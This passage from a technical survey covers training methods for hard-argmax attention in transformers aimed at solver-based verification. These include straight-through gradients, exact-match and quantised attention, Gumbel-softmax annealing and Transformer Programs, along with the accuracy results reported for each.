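At inference the head skips the softmax and takes the argmax of the raw scores, since the softmax doesn't change their ranking. Xu and colleagues justify step 3 by treating the one-hot vector as $p$ plus noise. This fits random sampling better than argmax, because a one-hot vector sampled from $p$ equals $p$ on average, so the noise has mean zero.

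Sampling makes the model compute a different function in training than at inference. With scores 2, 1 and 0, training selects position 1 about two-thirds of the time, while inference always selects it. The average output is 0.94 in training and 0 at inference. The mismatch grows with the number of queries in the network. If 128 queries each independently had a 90% chance of sampling their highest-scoring position, all of them would do so in about one forward pass in 700,000.

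The mismatch shrinks as the softmax weights approach one-hot, but straight-through training does not always push them there. In the example with a target of 2, the average gradient is proportional to the difference between the softmax-weighted average of the values and the target. Weights close to 0.6, 0 and 0.4 give a weighted average of 2, so the average update is about zero and training can settle there. With those weights, argmax selects position 1 and the output is 0. Training with the exact gradient would not stop there, because the expected loss is 3 and moving weight from position 3 to position 1 lowers it.

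Using the argmax in the forward pass during training removes the mismatch, but it also removes the exploration that sampling provides. It can keep scores close to a tie, where verification with a solver needs the most care. For example, if only the values 0 and 5 were available and stayed fixed, training would raise the score of 5 whenever the head selected 0 and lower it whenever the head selected 5.

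*Brain-Aligned Multi-Stream Video Transformers with Sparse Self-Selection* (2026) has a similar mismatch, since it adds random noise when choosing a single winner in training but not at inference. Either method still prepares a model for hard attention better than softmax training alone. When Xu and colleagues put an argmax into a translation model trained with softmax, translation quality clearly fell.

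Their preferred model uses hard attention only in the decoder, because hard attention in the encoder, which reads the source sentence, made translations worse. An exact encoding of that model would therefore still contain softmax. They aimed to speed up decoding and did not verify any properties of the trained models.

### Exact matches only

Brösamle (2026) introduced a stricter selection rule in *Latest Exact Match Attention* and trained much larger hard-attention models with it. Every query and key is a vector of 64 entries, each +1 or −1. A query copies the value of the latest earlier position whose key equals it exactly, and gets a zero vector if there is none. This is unique-hard attention with a rightmost rule and the added option of selecting nothing. Such a head would suit a solver because its scores are even integers and its query–key products have an exact linear encoding. Brösamle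 proved theorems about what these models can compute but did not verify trained ones.

Training needs two substitute gradients. The backward pass uses the derivative of tanh for the step that rounds queries and keys to ±1. For the matching step, it uses a smooth surrogate that goes from the latest position to the earliest and gives each one a share of the remaining attention weight. The share is $\sigma(\alpha(s - \theta))$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $s$ is the position's score, $\theta$ is a threshold, and $\alpha$ is a sharpness parameter, or inverse temperature. The full method also starts with the soft surrogate in the forward pass and gradually hardens it.

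To see whether gradual hardening was necessary, Brösamle trained a language model of 77 million parameters with the hard rule in the forward pass from the first step. No query ever matched a key, so every head always output zero. The model's final loss was 5.50 nats (natural-log units) per token, compared with 3.54 for the full method. The surrogate gradient could not help because two unrelated vectors of 64 signs have a score near 0, while the threshold is 63. At a sharpness of 2, this makes the sigmoid's input about −126, where its slope is effectively zero. An argmax head avoids this exact failure because it always selects a key.

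A second experiment tested the cap on backward sharpness. The full method raises the forward sharpness to 10 but caps the backward sharpness at 2, so the backward pass matches the forward pass less closely. Without the cap, the gradients of the query and key matrices vanished and the final loss was 0.13 nats worse. The slope of the sigmoid explains the size of the effect. At a score of 62, the closest possible miss to the threshold of 63, the gradient is about 0.21 with a sharpness of 2 and 0.0005 with a sharpness of 10.

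### Quantised softmax

The effect of the backward rule is clearest when the forward pass stays fixed. Zhu, Hu and Kozlowski (2026) compared backward rules this way in *Pretraining Transformers with Quantized Softmax in Attention*, using GPT-2-style language models, mostly with 124 million parameters. Their attention rounds each score to one of $K + 1$ grid levels, takes the exponential of the rounded score and divides by the sum. They call this forward pass hard because each position gets one grid value, but state that the attention "is not one-hot".

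None of their settings forces one-hot weights. In one version, the grid runs from the row's highest score down to 6 below it, and positions with lower scores get weight zero. With $K = 4$ the levels are 1.5 apart, so all positions scoring within 0.75 of the highest score share the largest weight. A row is one-hot only if every other score is more than 6 below the highest. In the other version, the grid runs from the row's lowest score to its highest, and even the lowest-scoring position gets a positive weight in exact arithmetic.

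Rounding has zero derivative almost everywhere, as argmax does, so Zhu and colleagues use the derivative of a piecewise-linear interpolation between the levels. They can apply this substitution to the weights before dividing by their sum, or to the finished probabilities. After 2.5 billion training tokens with $K = 4$, the models' losses exceeded that of an ordinary softmax model by these amounts:

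| Grid | Substitution before division | Substitution after division |
|---|---|---|
| Full range of the row | 0.89 nats | 0.06 nats |
| Fixed window | 0.04 nats | 0.02 nats |

A gap of 0.01 nats changes perplexity by about 1%, and a gap of 0.89 nats multiplies it by 2.4. Each cell is a single run, but the differences had the same direction in five shorter runs per setting and in a brief test of a billion-parameter model. With $K = 16$, the fixed window, and substitution before division, the gap was only 0.004 nats.

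In the worst case, the model kept spreading its scores apart, which widened the grid spacing to an average of 53. All positions with scores within about 26 of the top score then had equal weight, so the head came to resemble average-hard attention that treats even widely separated scores as tied. To test whether the backward rule was responsible, Zhu and colleagues switched it partway through a shorter run of 250 million tokens. Switching at 50 million tokens to the rule that applies the substitution after the division removed 97% of the final gap between the two rules.

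The exact derivative of the forward pass is not always the best choice either. One variant gave all positions on the same level the average of their exponentials, so that training could use the exact derivative. With $K = 4$ and the fixed window, it ended 0.14 nats behind softmax. Its gradient averages over positions on the same level and so does not distinguish between them, whereas the interpolation's gradient does.

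Computers round the subtraction and addition in $p + \text{sg}(y - p)$, so the two substitution rules produced slightly different forward passes, with losses up to 0.0003 nats apart. Zhu and colleagues repeated the $K = 4$ comparison with an exactly hard forward pass, using one run of 100 million tokens per setting, and the differences kept the same direction. One-hot weights avoid this rounding error because the formula returns exactly 0 or 1 under ordinary rounding to the nearest number.

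These results do not show how well argmax attention trains, because rounding keeps several positions while argmax keeps only one. The usual straight-through method for one-hot attention also leaves no choice of where to substitute, since it applies the substitution to the final probabilities. The closer parallel to argmax attention is that the weights adapt to the function they were trained with. One model with an interpolated grid of $K = 2$ was 0.005 nats worse than softmax on a test set, but 1.8 nats worse when exact softmax replaced its own attention.

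Rounded softmax might itself be exactly verifiable. With the fixed window and $K = 4$, every weight before division is one of six constants, so a MILP could use 0–1 variables to represent both the division and the products with the values. It would need up to six of these variables per position, compared with one for an argmax. The query–key products would remain as hard to encode as before. Zhu and colleagues did not verify their models.

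## Training with Gumbel noise and falling temperature

Training can start with smooth attention and sharpen it until it is almost an argmax. Backpropagation then needs no substitute gradient, because it uses the exact derivative of the function the model currently computes. One method lowers the temperature of an ordinary softmax. Another adds random noise to the scores and then lowers the temperature. Only the first method approaches the argmax of the original scores.

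### Sampling with an argmax

Gumbel noise is a random number $g = -\ln(-\ln u)$, where $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Add an independent Gumbel number to each score $s_j$ and take the argmax. Position $j$ wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}},$$

which is its softmax weight. If the scores are log-probabilities, the winner is a sample from those probabilities. This is the Gumbel-max fact.

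The proof converts the noisy scores into waiting times. The number $-\ln u_j$ follows an exponential distribution with rate 1, like the waiting time for an event that happens once per unit of time on average. The noisy score $s_j + g_j$ equals $-\ln\left(e^{-s_j}(-\ln u_j)\right)$, where $e^{-s_j}(-\ln u_j)$ is an exponential waiting time with rate $e^{s_j}$. The highest noisy score therefore corresponds to the shortest wait, and each of the independent exponential waits is the shortest with probability proportional to its rate.

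The Gumbel-softmax replaces the argmax in this procedure by a softmax with temperature $\tau$:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{(s_j + g_j)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{(s_k + g_k)/\tau}}.$$

Because the noise does not depend on the scores, the weights for any given draw are a smooth function of the scores, so backpropagation works as usual. The straight-through version outputs the winning position's value and uses these weights only for the gradient.

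The earlier example has scores 2, 1 and 0 and values 0, 2 and 5. If the random draws are $u = 0.3$, 0.8 and 0.5, the noise is −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37, and the noisy scores are 1.81, 2.50 and 0.37. The argmax then selects position 2, although position 1 has the highest score without noise.

| Temperature | Softmax weights | Output | Gumbel-softmax weights for this draw | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
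| 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.94 | 0.311, 0.616, 0.073 | 1.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995, 0.00005, 0.00000 | 0.0001 | 0.001, 0.999, 0.000 | 1.998 |
| Limit at 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 |

The temperature divides the noise as well as the score, so it never changes which position gets the largest weight. As the temperature falls, the Gumbel-softmax output approaches a random one-hot vector, which leaves the same mismatch between training and inference as in hard retrieval attention.

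The noise becomes harmless only if the scores themselves move apart. With 128 positions and 127 of them tied for second place, the top position is selected in 99.9% of draws once its score leads by about 11.75. Training can produce such a lead if the scores are free to grow, and it pushes them apart whenever a wrong draw raises the loss.

### How low the temperature must go

For an ordinary softmax, the score margin determines how close the weights are to one-hot. Suppose that one of $n$ positions has the highest score and every other score is at least $\gamma$ lower. The weight of each other position is then at most $e^{-\gamma/\tau}$ times the winner's weight, and the winner's weight is at most 1. Adding up the $n - 1$ other positions gives

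$$\text{weight off the winner} \le (n-1)\,e^{-\gamma/\tau}.$$

To keep this below a tolerance $\delta$, it is enough that

$$\tau \le \frac{\gamma}{\ln((n-1)/\delta)}.$$

For 128 positions, a margin of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.001, the temperature limit is $0.5/\ln 127{,}000$, or about 0.043. At or below this temperature, the output differs from the hard output by at most 0.001 times the range of the values. Lengthening the sequence to 1,024 positions lowers the limit only to 0.036, but cutting the margin to 0.05 divides it by ten.

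Attention is visibly soft for inputs near any tie in the scores. With two positions, the lower-scoring one keeps a weight above 0.001 until the scores differ by about $6.9\tau$. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ narrows this range proportionally but never eliminates it.

Cooling also affects learning. For two positions with a margin of 0.5, the table gives the derivative of the winner's weight with respect to its score:

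| Temperature | Weight on the loser | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.458 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.378 | 0.235 |
| 0.3 | 0.159 | 0.445 |
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.066 |
| 0.01 | $2 \times 10^{-22}$ | $2 \times 10^{-20}$ |

As the temperature falls, the derivative first grows and then shrinks toward zero, as the straight-through gradient does when its backward temperature falls. Lowering the temperature quickly can therefore lock in a wrong choice before the rest of the network can correct it.

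With Gumbel noise, the gradient's average over draws does not vanish at low temperatures. For the same two positions, it stays near 0.235 because the noise still produces near-ties. But at a temperature of 0.01, only about one draw in 40 brings the noisy scores within 0.05 of each other, and almost all of the gradient comes from those draws. The gradient from a single draw therefore has a standard deviation of about 2.0, more than eight times the average.

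### Simulating hard attention and transferring proofs

Yang and colleagues extended the margin argument from one head to a whole network. They start from an average-hard transformer, keep all its parameters, and replace the argmax by a softmax with temperature $\tau$. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest gap between a top score and any lower score, over all inputs of length $n$, and let $x_{\max}$ be the largest absolute entry of the input vectors, or 1 if that is larger. If the vectors entering a layer are already wrong by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the vectors leaving it are wrong by at most

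$$K x_{\max}\left(n\,e^{-\gamma/\tau} + \frac{x_{\max}}{\tau}\,\varepsilon\right),$$

where $K$ does not depend on the length. The first term is the new error from using a softmax. The second is the inherited error, which a lower temperature makes worse, because a cold softmax reacts strongly to small changes in scores.

Lowering the temperature still eventually shrinks the error bound, because the exponential shrinks faster than $1/\tau$ grows. For example, with $K = x_{\max} = 1$, $n = 128$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the bound at a temperature of 0.0425 is 0.001 after one layer and 0.024 after two. At a temperature of 0.02, the bound after two layers is below $10^{-7}$. By the theorem, a temperature of roughly $\gamma$ divided by a logarithm makes the final error as small as required, up to a constant that depends exponentially on the number of layers.

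Simulating unique-hard attention also requires a tie-breaking term, because softmax gives tied positions equal weight. For scores with a gap of at least 1, Yang and colleagues subtract $j/(2n)$ from the score of position $j$ to favour the leftmost. With 128 positions, the scores of tied neighbours then differ by 1/256, and their bound limits the error to 0.001 times the largest absolute value at a temperature of about 0.0005. Without ties, the margin bound would allow a temperature of 0.085 for an off-winner weight of 0.001.

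The gap is always positive in Yang and colleagues' setting because there are only finitely many strings of each length. But it can be small, and they list known hand-built models whose gaps shrink like $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or $1/n^3$. At 128 positions, a gap of $1/n^2$ would need a temperature of about 0.000005 to satisfy the margin bound for a single head. The theorem concerns models with given weights and does not show that training finds them. Yang and colleagues also did not run a solver on any model.

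A property proved for the hard model can fail for the soft one even when their attention weights are very similar. In the earlier example with scores $x$, $1-x$ and 0.2 and values 0, 2 and 5, a solver proved that the hard output never exceeds 2. At $x = 0$ and a temperature of 0.1, the softmax puts less than 0.0004 of its weight off the winner, but its output is 2.0009. The hard output is already exactly 2 at this point, so even a tiny weight on the value 5 is enough to break the bound.

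Slack does not help with every property. The unique-hard head never outputs a number between 0.5 and 1.5, but the softmax output takes every value in that range, however low the temperature is, because it changes continuously from about 2 to about 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. A small error can also grow later in the network. If the next layer compared this output with 2.0005, the comparison would give different results for the two models.

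A valid transfer therefore needs a lower bound on the margin, a bound on how errors grow through the remaining layers, and a property that tolerates the resulting error. This is possible in principle for discrete inputs. If acceptance and rejection produce outputs a fixed distance apart, an error of less than half that distance leaves every decision unchanged. But a model with a temperature low enough to guarantee this is already almost an argmax model, and deploying the argmax model instead removes the need for the transfer.

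### Transformer Programs

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) used Gumbel noise to choose the model's weights as well as its attention. They wanted to train transformers that convert exactly into readable Python code, so they restricted what each part of the network can store and compute.

Every position holds a list of named variables, such as its token and position number. Each variable takes one of $k$ values and has its own block of $k$ coordinates, where one coordinate is 1 and the rest are 0. A head appends its output as a new variable instead of adding it to existing ones, so variables never mix. A model with two layers, one head per layer and $k = 10$ ends with four variables, or 40 coordinates, at each position.

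A categorical head, the main type, works as follows:

1. Three one-hot vectors, called gates, choose which variable serves as the query, which as the key and which as the value.
2. A predicate matrix of size $k \times k$, with exactly one 1 in each row, assigns one matching key value to every query value. A position scores 1 if its key matches and 0 otherwise.
3. A bias reduces the scores of distant matches, so the argmax selects the closest one. The query's own position gets the lowest bias.
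4. If nothing matches, the head raises the score of the first token to 1 and selects that.
5. The head copies the chosen variable from the selected position.

One trained model solves a small lookup task. Its input alternates letters and numbers, as in "a1b2b2a", and it must output the number that followed the final letter when it appeared earlier, here 1. At each position, the first head uses position numbers to find the previous token and copies it, so the "1" is labeled "a". The second head uses the current token as its query and these labels as its keys. The final "a" matches the label on the "1", so the head copies "1". If the letter has not appeared before, the head selects the first token, a start marker, and the model can output "unknown".

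Even this two-head model has about $2 \times 10^{22}$ possible settings of its gates and predicate matrices, which is too many to try. Friedman and colleagues instead learn a probability distribution over the settings. Each gate and each row of a predicate matrix has its own real-valued parameters, which define the probabilities of its options. Each training step draws one relaxed set of weights with the Gumbel-softmax, runs the network with them and backpropagates to the parameters. The temperature falls from 3.0 to 0.01 by the same factor at every step, so it is below 0.1 for the last 40% of training.

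After training, Friedman and colleagues extract a discrete model by setting each gate and row to its most probable option and replacing the relaxed attention with argmax. If the probabilities are still spread out, training may have seldom sampled this model. The two-head model has 26 such choices, so if the most probable option of each had a probability of 0.9, only about 6% of fully discrete samples would match the extracted model. The relevant accuracy is therefore that of the extracted model, which exceeded 99% on five of seven small algorithmic tasks.

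The paper defines the attention weights during training as the Gumbel-softmax of the scores. A reimplementation will behave differently depending on whether it takes the logarithms of the scores first. If the scores 1 and 0 enter the formula directly, a single match among eight keys is selected in only 28% of draws, at any temperature. Taking the logarithms first ensures that a position without a match is never selected.

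Larger models add numerical heads and feed-forward modules. Numerical heads use the same gates and predicate matrices but count by adding up the values at all matching positions, so they are not hard attention in the sense used here. Each feed-forward module reads two variables and outputs one of $k$ values by an argmax, so it is a finite lookup table. The only unrestricted real-valued arithmetic in the deployed model is in the final linear classifier. The design suits a solver because every internal variable has a known finite range. Friedman and colleagues examined the programs with a debugger but did not prove properties of them.

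The restrictions make the search difficult. A two-layer program can reverse a string of any length. One head finds the position of the end marker, a feed-forward module subtracts the current position from it, and a second head reads the token at the resulting position. Friedman and colleagues set parts of this program by hand and trained the rest, using inputs of up to 16 tokens and a vocabulary of 16. The inner weights of the feed-forward module and the classifier always started at random values.

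| Further parts that started at random | Accuracy per token in three runs (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9, 99.9, 80.8 |
| Feed-forward inputs | 95.1, 94.1, 95.3 |
| First head's predicate matrix | 99.1, 83.9, 78.2 |
| First head's gates | 35.5, 44.1, 41.8 |
| Second head's predicate matrix | 37.9, 40.3, 18.5 |
| Second head's gates | 17.1, 13.7, 20.2 |
| All of them | 23.2, 23.6, 24.1 |

Since the architecture can express the solution, the failures come from optimisation. Friedman and colleagues conclude that attention is harder to learn than the feed-forward module. The evidence is clear for the gates and the second head, but the results with a random first predicate matrix overlap with those from runs that started with every part in place. Training with random gates in the second head did worse than training from a fully random start, so starting with most of a correct program can be worse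 than starting with none of it. This is probably because a gate and its predicate matrix are useful only together, so improving either one alone may not lower the loss.

### Adaptive Transformer Programs

Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, changed the relaxation because they found that the Gumbel-softmax often settles on poor programs and does not encourage sparse ones. Their sampler mixes two sets of weights computed from noisy scores, one by softmax and one by sparsemax:

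$$\alpha = (1 - c)\,\alpha_{\text{softmax}} + c\,\alpha_{\text{sparsemax}}, \qquad c = \frac{\tau_1 - \tau}{\tau_1 - \tau_2}.$$

The mixing weight $c$ rises from 0 to 1 as the temperature falls from $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$. Training therefore starts with a softmax, which allows exploration by giving every option some weight, and shifts to the sparser alternative.

Sparsemax gives exactly one-hot weights at a positive temperature $\tau$ whenever the highest noisy score leads the next by at least $\tau$. At a temperature of 0.1, a lead of 0.1 is enough, whereas a softmax over 128 positions may need a lead of nearly 1.2 to put 99.9% of its weight on the top position. Once the weights are one-hot, the gradient through sparsemax is exactly zero. Because the scores still include noise, the selected option may differ from the one that extraction will choose.

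The second change lets a head combine the yes-or-no matches of Transformer Programs with real-valued scores. A small network measures how far the categorical attention is from a learned reference and outputs a gate $g$ between 0 and 1. The attention weights are $g$ times the categorical weights plus $(1 - g)$ times the score-based weights. If the two parts select different positions and $g$ is strictly between 0 and 1, the combined weights are not one-hot. A solver could treat such a head as unique-hard attention only if the deployed program rounded $g$ to 0 or 1 and selected a single position in the score-based part. The third change adds position information to the values that numerical heads sum.

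Lai-Dang and colleagues report higher accuracy than Transformer Programs on six of eight small tasks, a tie on one and a slightly lower result on sorting. The largest gain, from 66.8% to 91.8%, was on counting, for each token, how many distinct tokens occur as often as it does. But Friedman and colleagues had reported 98.4% for Transformer Programs on that task, and against that baseline the new result would be a drop. The programs Lai-Dang and colleagues produced were 5% to 33% shorter on all eight tasks. For one question-classification dataset, the length fell from 5,520 lines to 827, and accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.6%.

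An ablation on one task, listing tokens in order of frequency, separates the sampler from the other changes:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer Programs | 76.4 | 1,334 |
| New sampler only | 73.6 | 920 |
| Both new attention types, old sampler | 78.6 | 938 |
| All three changes | 80.8 | 894 |

The sampler alone shortened the program by almost a third but reduced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. Adding it to the new attention types raised accuracy by 2.2 points. The table covers only one task and doesn't report variation between runs, so it is stronger evidence for the claim that the sampler finds shorter programs than for the claim that it finds more accurate ones.

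### The Discrete Transformer

Transformer Programs represent every quantity as one of a fixed number of categories, which rules out tasks with real-valued intermediate results. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi et al., 2026) removed this limit with the Discrete Transformer, in which each variable is a single real number. As in Transformer Programs, each module appends its output to the list of variables. One-hot selections determine which variables a module reads.

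An attention head selects one number as its query and one as its key. It converts each into a vector by interpolating between learned vectors at fixed points on the number line. The score is the scaled dot product of the two vectors plus a learned bias for the distance between positions. The head then copies a raw number from the selected position, without a value matrix. Small feed-forward modules, usually with two inputs and one output, do the arithmetic, and a linear layer combines the results.

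An exact encoding needs quadratic constraints when the inputs are continuous, because each score is the product of two piecewise-linear functions. When the inputs are integers from a known range, the encoding can instead use a table of scores for a first-layer head. Zhang and colleagues did not pass their models to a solver.

Training uses the mixed sampler of Lai-Dang and colleagues for both the selections and the attention, with the temperature falling geometrically from 10 to 0.1. The mixing weight depends linearly on the temperature, so the mixture shifts toward sparsemax early. Its two parts are equal after about 15% of training, and halfway through, when the temperature is 1, sparsemax makes up 91% of it.

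The benchmark has 29 tasks on short sequences, mostly of ten numbers. On 20 of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers, the program extracted from the network had an accuracy of 1.00 after rounding. The exceptions were binary addition (0.99), balanced brackets (0.98), binary division by 3 (0.67) and a simulation of magnetic motion (0.02). The networks for the last two had mean squared errors of 0.22 and 112 in training, so extraction was not the main cause of their programs' low accuracy. On the five tasks with continuous values, such as an exponential moving average, the programs' root mean squared errors were all below 0.01.

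To see when a network becomes discrete, Zhang and colleagues tracked two quantities on five tasks. One is the difference between the loss with every selection replaced by its argmax and the loss of the relaxed network. The other is the share of one-hot selections, excluding attention, whose current argmax matches their final one. The relaxed loss fell first. The difference fell slightly later, as the selections approached their final settings, and the delay was clearest on the harder tasks. The network thus learned to produce the right outputs with blended selections before it settled on discrete ones.

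A low training loss is therefore not a sufficient reason to stop. A checkpoint from between the two drops would perform well as a relaxed network but worse with argmax selections. The second measure compares each epoch with the final epoch, so it must reach 100% even if the final selections are wrong. The loss with argmax selections is the better guide because it measures the discrete network directly.

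Training error was also lower when the temperature fell more slowly. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with many more modules than it needed on a task that simulates a spring, and spread the same temperature range over 25, 50 or 100 epochs. The training errors were 0.0037, 0.0000024 and 0.0000004, respectively. They suggest that training takes time to determine which of the redundant modules the network will use. The longer schedules also included more training steps, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of temperature.

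The final conversion to code is less exact than for Transformer Programs, whose code computes the same function as the discrete model it came from. Zhang and colleagues classify each attention head by checking on validation data whether it usually copies from a fixed distance or selects the largest or smallest number in a window. They fit a formula to each feed-forward module by symbolic regression, which searches for a short expression that matches the module's recorded inputs and outputs. The resulting program can agree with the network on all the data and still differ elsewhere, so a proof about the program would not cover the network.

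## Accuracy and training stability when the deployed attention is hard

A solver verifies the argmax model, so accuracy should be measured with the argmax in place. This accuracy can be lower than a softmax model's for three reasons. There may be no weights that make the hard model compute the right function (*lost expressive power*). Such weights may exist, but training does not find them (*failed optimisation*). Or a trained soft model may lose accuracy when discrete choices replace its soft ones and its weights stay the same (*drop on hardening*). Testing the model before and after this replacement measures the drop directly. The other two causes are harder to tell apart because both lead to low accuracy after training.

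### Machine translation

Machine translation provided an early practical test, now mainly of historical interest. Xu and colleagues trained the original 2017 transformer design in two sizes, Base and Big, with either softmax or hard retrieval attention in the decoder. They used the WMT14 benchmark of news translation and measured quality in BLEU, which scores the overlap with human reference translations from 0 to 100:

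| Model | Translation | Softmax decoder | Hard decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | English–German | 27.55 | 27.73 |
| Base | English–French | 39.54 | 39.39 |
| Big | English–German | 28.63 | 28.42 |
| Big | English–French | 41.52 | 41.81 |

The hard decoder scored higher in two comparisons and lower in two, and no difference reached 0.3 BLEU. A later benchmark, WMT17, covers translation between English and six other languages in both directions, with 0.2 to 52 million training sentence pairs. The hard decoder averaged 0.07 BLEU less than softmax over these 12 directions. The largest loss was 0.26, from Czech to English, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Hard attention may still lower scores slightly, with a larger loss when there is more training data. The average loss was 0.19 BLEU for Czech and Russian, the languages with the most training pairs, and 0.01 for the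 other four.

Xu and colleagues also changed the decoder's attention after training, which isolates the drop on hardening. These are the English–German scores for the Base model:

| Attention in training | Softmax at inference | Argmax at inference |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 27.55 | 26.30 |
| Hard | 27.80 | 27.73 |

Using argmax at inference lowered the softmax-trained model's score by more than a point but barely affected the model trained with hard attention. The mismatch between random sampling in training and argmax at inference therefore did little harm here.

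With hard attention in the encoder as well, the score fell to 26.60. Xu and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The encoder may be harder to optimise because its gradients arrive only through the decoder. Alternatively, the model may have lost expressive power, because each hard head reads only one token and a source position may need information from more tokens than a layer has heads. They did not run an experiment to distinguish between these explanations. The 26.60 result is the more relevant one for exact verification because only that model has no softmax attention.

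Hard attention in the decoder raised the decoding rate from 150 to 215 sentences per second, a factor of 1.43. Making the encoder's attention hard as well raised the factor only to 1.46. In a separate timing of the attention operations, softmax took 18.5 seconds to normalise the scores and combine the values, while hard attention took 5.0 seconds to find the maximum and copy one value. Comparing queries with keys took another 14.4 seconds with either method.

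### Language models

Large language models with hard attention at inference are more recent. In September 2026, Brösamle reported training models of 29 to 834 million parameters with exact-match attention on educational web pages, using about 20 tokens per parameter. He compared them with softmax transformers of the same depth and width. From 77 million parameters up, each hard model had the same loss as a softmax model with 55% to 57% as many parameters. The largest hard model therefore predicted text about as well as a softmax model of roughly 470 million parameters.

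Exact matching is a stricter rule than argmax, so this gap does not measure how much argmax attention itself hurts performance. In a control experiment, a 77-million-parameter model kept the soft surrogate used in training, which favours recent positions, but used ordinary real-valued queries and keys. It had a slightly lower loss than softmax, so the preference for recent positions does not explain the gap. The remaining possible causes are the restriction to ±1 entries, the exact matching, and the process of hardening.

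Brösamle thinks the training method contributes to the gap. About 10% of the heads in the largest model never find a match, so they contribute nothing. Training the 77-million-parameter model on five times as many tokens lowered its loss, as expected, but made it worse at recalling earlier text at every distance he measured.

One test of recall used rare two-token phrases that occur twice in a document. The second token of the repeated phrase is easy to predict if the model can find the first occurrence. At the greatest distances, the earlier occurrence lowered the hard model's loss by 2.1 nats, compared with only 0.7 nats for gated DeltaNet, an architecture that compresses all earlier text into a memory of fixed size. At short distances the hard model did worse than gated DeltaNet, and the softmax model did better than the hard model at every distance. The models' training also differed.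 The softmax model and gated DeltaNet received extra training on texts of 16,384 tokens, but the hard model did not, because such training had made its recall worse.

Another test hides a seven-digit number among many repetitions of one filler sentence. The softmax model found the number almost every time in inputs of up to about 16,000 tokens, while gated DeltaNet failed on long inputs. In the hard model, each repetition of the filler overwrites the same keys with new values, and with $L$ layers those values stop changing after at most $L$ repetitions. If the model can retrieve the number at that point, it can retrieve it after any number of further repetitions. On harder retrieval tasks, both the hard model and gated DeltaNet rarely answered correctly.

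Hardening can also improve accuracy. Brösamle trained a two-layer model with one head per layer to read pairs of symbols and then return the partner of each queried symbol. After training with only eight pairs, the hard model answered almost perfectly with 4,096 pairs. The soft surrogate handled only a few hundred, because it gives every non-matching position a small weight and these weights add up. Setting them to zero in the soft model restored most of its accuracy on long inputs, and exact matching does this automatically. However, high learning rates disrupted the hardening phase, so Brösamle had to lower the rate there to get this result.

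### Hard selection in image models

A few older image models also became more accurate with a discrete choice. In *GroupViT*, Xu, De Mello and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to divide photographs into regions, using only images and their captions. Its grouping step assigns each image segment to the single highest-scoring group. They measured accuracy as the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, then averaged. On the PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs, hard grouping scored 36.7% and soft grouping 12.0%. With an additional training objective based on nouns from the captions, the scores were 39.3% and 25.1%. They think soft grouping probably did worse because it lets every group contain a little of every segment, which makes the groups hard to label.

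These gains do not show that argmax attention works throughout a transformer, because the layers around the grouping step still use softmax. The selection also runs in the opposite direction from ordinary attention. The argmax assigns each segment to a group, and the group then averages all the segments assigned to it.

*Contrastive Grouping with Transformer for Referring Image Segmentation* (2023) reports a smaller gain in a model that outlines the object named in a sentence. Hard assignment improved the result by 1.63%, but setting the Gumbel-softmax temperature to 0.1 reduced accuracy by about 1.3%, so most of the gain depended on a suitable temperature. Outside transformers, Elsayed and colleagues built a convolutional network in 2019 that correctly classified 75% of ImageNet photographs using less than a third of each image. It was still less accurate than common networks that use the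 whole image.

### Transformer Programs and their baselines

Transformer Programs make almost every internal choice discrete, so they are a harder test than a translation model with a hard decoder. Friedman and colleagues trained them in 2023 on seven small algorithmic tasks. Inputs had at most 16 tokens for the two bracket tasks and at most eight for the others. The standard version includes numerical heads, which sum values and so are not hard attention. A second set of models had only heads that copy from one position:

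| Task | Accuracy with numerical heads (%) | Accuracy with copying heads only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the input | 99.79 | 99.75 |
| Sort the input | 99.83 | 99.99 |
| Check brackets of one type | 99.30 | 99.43 |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.09 | 99.17 |
| Histogram: count each token's occurrences | 100.00 | 83.20 |
| Double histogram: count the tokens that occur equally often | 98.40 | 55.89 |
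| Frequency ranking: list tokens by frequency | 75.69 | 64.13 |

All figures are per-token accuracy after discretisation. For each, Friedman and colleagues trained models of several sizes with five random seeds and chose the one that did best on validation data.

Unique-hard attention was enough for reversing, sorting and bracket matching at this scale, but accuracy fell by 12 to 43 percentage points on the three tasks that require counting. This suggests lost expressive power, because a head that copies one value cannot add up many values in one step. However, several copying heads combined with lookup tables can count over a short input, so training may instead have failed to find that solution.

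Friedman and colleagues then raised the maximum length and the vocabulary size from 8 to 16. Standard transformers were more accurate on every task except the two histogram tasks, which suit the numerical heads. In the hardest setting, standard transformers led by more than 50 percentage points. Both kinds of model became less accurate as the tasks grew, but standard transformers declined much more slowly.

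On ordinary text, the comparison looks more favourable. In a 2003 benchmark of news articles, the task is to mark the names of people, organisations and places. Friedman and colleagues used only copying heads here and measured F1, which combines the share of marked names that are correct (precision) with the share of true names that the model finds (recall):

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
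| Most common label for each word | 82.8 | 55.1 | 66.2 |
| Standard transformer | 80.4 | 62.7 | 70.5 |
| Transformer Program | 81.0 | 71.8 | 76.1 |

The Transformer Program scores 5.6 points higher than the standard transformer, but that transformer is a weak baseline, only 4.3 points better than a table that ignores context and gives each word its most common label. Both networks started from existing word vectors, learned everything else from about 14,000 sentences, and used a vocabulary of only the 10,000 most common words. The experiment shows that a fully discrete model can use context to recognise names, but not that hard attention would match a strong language model at this task.

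Four sentence-classification datasets are even less informative about attention. On three of them, a classifier that only counts words came within 1.2 points of the Transformer Program, so attention could add little. On the fourth, where the task is to sort questions by topic, the word-counting classifier reached 74.8% accuracy, the Transformer Program 85.6% and the standard transformer 88.6%.

### Whole answers and random seeds

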